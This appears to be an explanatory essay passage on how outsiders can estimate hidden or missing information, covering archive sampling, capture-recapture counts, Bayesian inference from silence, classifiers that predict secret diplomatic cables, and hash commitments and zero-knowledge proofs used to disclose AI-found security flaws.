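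Even a low limit can allow many missing records. The CIA put about 930,000 declassified documents online in 2017. If an outsider checked 300 of them and found them all, as many as 9,300 others could still be missing. Lowering that number to 93 would take 30,000 checks.

The limit is also an upper bound rather than a best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback compared the rule with methods that use existing knowledge, and warned that caution can backfire. Thirty successful checks rule out only losses above about 10%. If similar archives have lost one record in a thousand, a historian who planned for a 10% loss would be far too pessimistic.

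The method assumes a random sample from a complete list made before the closure, and this is the assumption that fails most easily. A historian who sampled the present catalogue of China's Foreign Ministry archive would find every record in the sample, because officials removed the catalogue entries along with the files. Old footnotes avoid this problem but are not a random sample, since historians cite the papers they find most interesting, and officials may also be more likely to withdraw those papers.

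### How many did both researchers miss?

Two researchers who search separately can estimate how many missing records neither has found. Suppose one identifies 60, the other identifies 45, and 15 appear on both lists. The second researcher has found 15 of the first one's 60, or a quarter. If the second researcher also found a quarter of all the missing records, the 45 they found are a quarter of the total:

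60 × 45 / 15 = 180.

Together the two have identified 60 + 45 − 15 = 90 different records, so about 90 more remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The method's weak point is that it assumes the two searches are independent. Historians read one another's footnotes and look for the same famous episodes, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. If the overlap were 30 instead of 15, the estimate would fall to 90, even though the number of missing records had not changed. If the researchers had divided the boxes between them and overlapped on only five records, the estimate would rise to 540. Neither researcher can find a missing record in a box nobody has opened, so the method usually gives too low a total.

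Two AI companies could use this method to estimate how many flaws both have missed in a system. Outsiders would need the companies' figures to do the same for the withheld cryptographic weaknesses. Even then, models trained in similar ways probably find the same easy flaws first, which would again make the estimated total too low.

### How much does silence prove?

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a government has restricted research on some subject. Publication would stop in 90% of cases with a restriction, but also in 30% of cases without one, because researchers move on or run out of money. The outsider then notices that publication has stopped.

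Out of 1,000 such subjects, 100 would be restricted, and 90 of those would fall silent. Another 270 of the 900 unrestricted subjects would also fall silent. Only 90 of the 360 silent subjects would therefore be restricted:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

Silence raises the probability from 10% to 25%, so a restriction is still less likely than not.

The 30% is the least reliable number, because outsiders rarely know how often a subject goes quiet for ordinary reasons. The estimated probability of a hidden restriction falls to 14% if the true figure is 60%, and rises to 77% if it is 3%. Georgy Flyorov could reasonably assume a low figure for fission in 1942.

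A second clue as strong as the first would raise the probability from 25% to 50%, but only if the two were independent. A war could explain both why publication stopped and why well-known scientists were absent from conferences, so counting these as independent clues would exaggerate the evidence.

If officials release enough harmless papers that restricted subjects fall silent no more often than unrestricted ones, silence tells an outsider nothing.

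### Predicting which cables were secret

Historians usually detect restrictions one document at a time. Connelly's group tested whether a computer could learn the general pattern of official secrecy. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) studied State Department cables from 1973 to 1978, which the National Archives had released with their original markings: Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified.

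The group used 981,083 cables that had usable text and keywords. It gave its programs only information that existed before a cable was sent, such as the text, the subject line, the keywords, and the sender and recipient. It tested 12 kinds of program and combined the best seven. It trained them on part of the collection and tested them on cables not used in training.

The results depended on what the group counted as secret. In the table below, recall is the share of target cables that the programs flagged, and precision is the share of flagged cables that were targets.

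| Target group | Compared with | Target's share of the cables | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential and Secret | Unclassified | 62% | 90% | 89% |
| Confidential and Secret | Unclassified only | 47% | 92% | 93% |
| Confidential and Secret | Unclassified and Limited Official Use | 34% | 78% | 84% |
| Secret | Everything else | 6% | 62% | 80% |

According to the study's summary, the programs identified 90% of classified cables with under 11% false positives, meaning that under 11% of the cables they flagged were actually unclassified. They flagged about 19% of all the unclassified cables. The label "Limited Official Use" caused much of the confusion because the government had never defined it.

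The programs were much worse at finding the most sensitive cables, missing more than a third of the 62,312 Secret ones. They classified 96.6% of all cables correctly in this task, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 94%.

Some misses were understandable. One Secret cable from Cairo was a booking for two visitors to stay a week at the Mena House hotel, and nothing in the wording shows why the booking mattered. In other cases the label was wrong. The group found hundreds of cables labeled unclassified that had originally been confidential, including one about Japanese sensitivity over American inspections of nuclear facilities.

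The accuracy of a program trained on officials' decisions is limited by how consistent those decisions are. High accuracy therefore shows that secrecy was fairly predictable, but not that it was justified. In 2016, the group knew of no controlled experiment on how often officials agree about what to classify.

A program like this could help outsiders find documents that officials treated differently from similar ones. The group also suggested using it to identify officials who often depart from the usual practice. But the program needs some information about each document, so it can't detect one that is missing from both the catalogue and the shelf.

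### The cables with no text

The archive had withheld the text of another 410,539 cables but released basic details about them. About 73% had been unclassified from the start, and only 5.2% were Secret, almost the same share as among the released cables. Many contained personal information. Someone who knew only how many cables were withheld would probably have guessed a different reason.

The group found a more suspicious pattern among 128,026 cables that the archive had meant to release in full but whose electronic text was missing. Text was missing for 22% of Secret cables, compared with 6.5% of cables marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use. The gaps were concentrated in 1975 and 1976 and ended when Henry Kissinger left office as secretary of state. One gap covers almost all of December 1–15, 1975, when President Ford and Kissinger met President Suharto of Indonesia and approved his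 plan to conquer East Timor.

The National Archives said the State Department had lost some texts while moving data between computer systems and had deliberately deleted others. Many of these texts survive on microfilm, and the Jakarta cable about the Suharto meeting survived on paper.

The study's counts weaken the case for a cover-up. Nearly all the cables with missing text show one of two error messages instead. Of the 46,876 cables with a "text index" error, 32% were Secret, compared with 5% of the 72,850 with an "expand" error, which is about the same as in the whole collection. The "text index" error therefore accounts for almost all of the excess of missing Secret cables, but the Jakarta cable has the "expand" error.

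An error that affected ordinary and Secret cables equally looks more like the result of a damaged batch than of a search for embarrassing papers. The "text index" error is harder to explain, though a fault in a part of the system that held sensitive traffic could have caused it. Souza and colleagues did not infer a motive, since Kissinger's staff were dealing with many other subjects in the same weeks.

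### Newer classifiers

Later researchers found that a program in this kind of study can learn to look for classification marks without learning anything about the cables' subject. Cables often contain these marks, such as a "(C)" for confidential at the start of a paragraph.

Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, measured the effect of removing the markings from diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. A simple program based on word frequencies was right 99% of the time on the original texts and 86% of the time on a set of 16,000 cables with the markings removed. The best program tested, a language model called BERT, reached 89% and missed about 13% of the sensitive cables.

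Some markings probably remained in the 1970s cables too, since Souza and colleagues could tell from the text that some mislabeled cables had been confidential. But the effect can't have been as large, because the programs would hardly have missed 38% of the Secret cables if most of them had contained the word "Secret".

Other recent results are similar or weaker. For *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), Gelbard and Hamilton of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory trained programs on several kinds of declassified documents. Their best program found just over 70% of the Top Secret documents, a classification level missing from the 1970s cables. They cautioned that they had little training data and that the human labels were uncertain.

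In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested whether a small language model could recognize single sentences that contain internal deliberations, which American agencies may withhold when answering freedom of information requests. They chose a model that can run on an agency's own computer because officials often can't send unreviewed documents to an outside company.

The test used 4,502 sentences from the files of two Clinton White House officials, 1,291 of which human reviewers had marked as deliberative. The model's best version found about 1,030 of these (80%) but wrongly flagged about 870 other sentences, so only 54% of its flags were correct. An agency that deleted everything the model flagged would withhold a lot of harmless text. Earlier programs also performed differently depending on whose files they processed and who had reviewed them, so they may have partly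 learned one reviewer's habits.

The US State Department already uses a model of this kind to review old cables. According to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), staff trained it on human decisions about cables from 1995 to 1997, then used it on those from 1998. By June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number people had to read themselves by 80%. Staff still check samples and read the cables the model is unsure about.

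A State Department official said that the model was as accurate as human reviewers 97–99% of the time, according to the National Security Archive's *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many cables needed protection. If only 2% did, a model that released everything would be right 98% of the time. A model trained on past decisions may also repeat earlier reviewers' excessive caution, and apply it more consistently than they did.

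### Publishing a hash of a secret

A cryptographic commitment is a trace that the secret's owner leaves on purpose, unlike the accidental traces that statistical methods rely on. The owner publishes a hash of the withheld text, a digital fingerprint that changes completely if a single letter of the text changes. OpenAI and Anthropic could have released such a hash for their cryptographic findings.

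This works if the hash function, which computes the fingerprint, prevents anyone from working out the text from its hash or constructing two texts with the same hash. If a company could construct two such texts, it could prepare an alarming version and a reassuring one, then choose later which to reveal.

Anthropic has used commitments for software flaws since April 7, 2026, when Carlini and colleagues announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of such flaws. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of reports on several flaws and attacks, including ones affecting web browsers and a smartphone's lock screen, and promised to reveal each report within 135 days of notifying those responsible for the software.

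The company now keeps a public ledger of hashes for flaws it has reported or plans to report. On November 2, 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic (2026). The company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and developers had fixed 629 of them.

Each entry at first shows only a hash and a date. A severity rating appears once Anthropic has told the software's developers about the flaw, and the project's name and the type of flaw appear when the agreed period of secrecy ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that outsiders can then download the original text, which includes the technical details and the steps for reproducing the flaw, and check it against the hash.

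OpenAI does not seem to have published a similar ledger. According to its disclosure policy, it reports flaws privately and usually publishes them only with the consent of those responsible for the software (OpenAI).

### What the ledger cannot prove

A hash proves nothing about a text that is still secret. Carlini and colleagues admitted this in a footnote, writing that the files "could be empty". If the company never reveals the text, outsiders learn only that it once published a hash.

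The dates in Anthropic's ledger don't prove when a finding existed either, because they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. Proving that a finding existed on a certain day requires a copy of the ledger that someone outside the company had saved by then. Outsiders would also need saved copies to check that the company keeps its promise never to remove a hash.

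The ledger also does not show that Anthropic has disclosed everything. By November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, about five times the number of entries. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% of them, so many of the rest may be mistakes. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had confirmed many other flaws and had not yet had time to report them.

A dishonest company could publish hashes of several contradictory predictions and reveal only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder, because withdrawn entries stay visible with their hash and date. Outsiders can count these entries but can't read any that the company withdrew before revealing. Most withdrawals may be harmless, because correcting a report also creates a new hash and marks the old entry as withdrawn.

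A short finding needs extra protection. If the secret text were just "The model passed the test", anyone could guess the sentence, compute its hash and compare it with the published one. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it. Anthropic's reports on software flaws are long enough that nobody is likely to guess the exact wording.

A commitment is also only as strong as its hash function. Anthropic's cryptographic research in 2026 included an attack on SHA-1, an older hash function, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. The ledger uses SHA-3, which has a different design and is probably still safe. Some of the government's post-quantum standards rely on SHA-3, and the AI companies said in December that those standards were unaffected.

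When Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses they had found, neither published hashes of them, though Anthropic had been publishing hashes of software flaws for eight months. A hash would not have identified the vulnerable systems or revealed the method. Separate hashes might have revealed the number of weaknesses, but each company could have avoided this by putting all its findings in one document and hashing that.

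Hashes would help outsiders detect unreported AI tests only if developers had to publish the hashes before knowing the results. Suppose a developer had to publish a hash of each test plan before running the test, and later reveal either the result or a reason for withholding it. If it revealed five results and withheld an alarming sixth, outsiders would see a hash with no result. A developer could still run a test without publishing a hash, but that would break a clear rule.

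### Proving what a secret contains

A more advanced technique, the zero-knowledge proof, can establish more about a hidden text than its date. It lets others verify a claim without seeing the information behind it. In March 2026, Google researchers and their coauthors announced a way for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources to break the cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. They withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions for the attack, and published a zero-knowledge proof instead. The proof was meant to show that the circuits worked and needed no more than a stated number of operations and qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the aim was to support the resource estimates without helping attackers.

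The security firm Trail of Bits found flaws in the software that checked the proof. The firm forged a proof that the software accepted, for a circuit that supposedly needed 8.3 million operations instead of Google's 17 million. Google fixed the flaws, and its scientific claims were unaffected, according to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). But until the fix, a valid-looking proof was not reliable evidence that a circuit existed.

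The secret itself lasted about two months. Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement, recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published circuits that needed similar resources. Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers, one of which described a more efficient way to multiply.

Gidney had expected this and concluded that researchers should publish such results openly. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn whom to threaten for the details. A bare hash avoids most of these problems because it does not reveal the subject, but it gives defenders no warning.

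Zero-knowledge proofs also work only for claims that a computer can check, such as the number of operations in a circuit. Assessing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon requires experiments with people and expert judgment. To check a finding like that, outsiders still need an auditor who can read the full report and question the people who wrote it.
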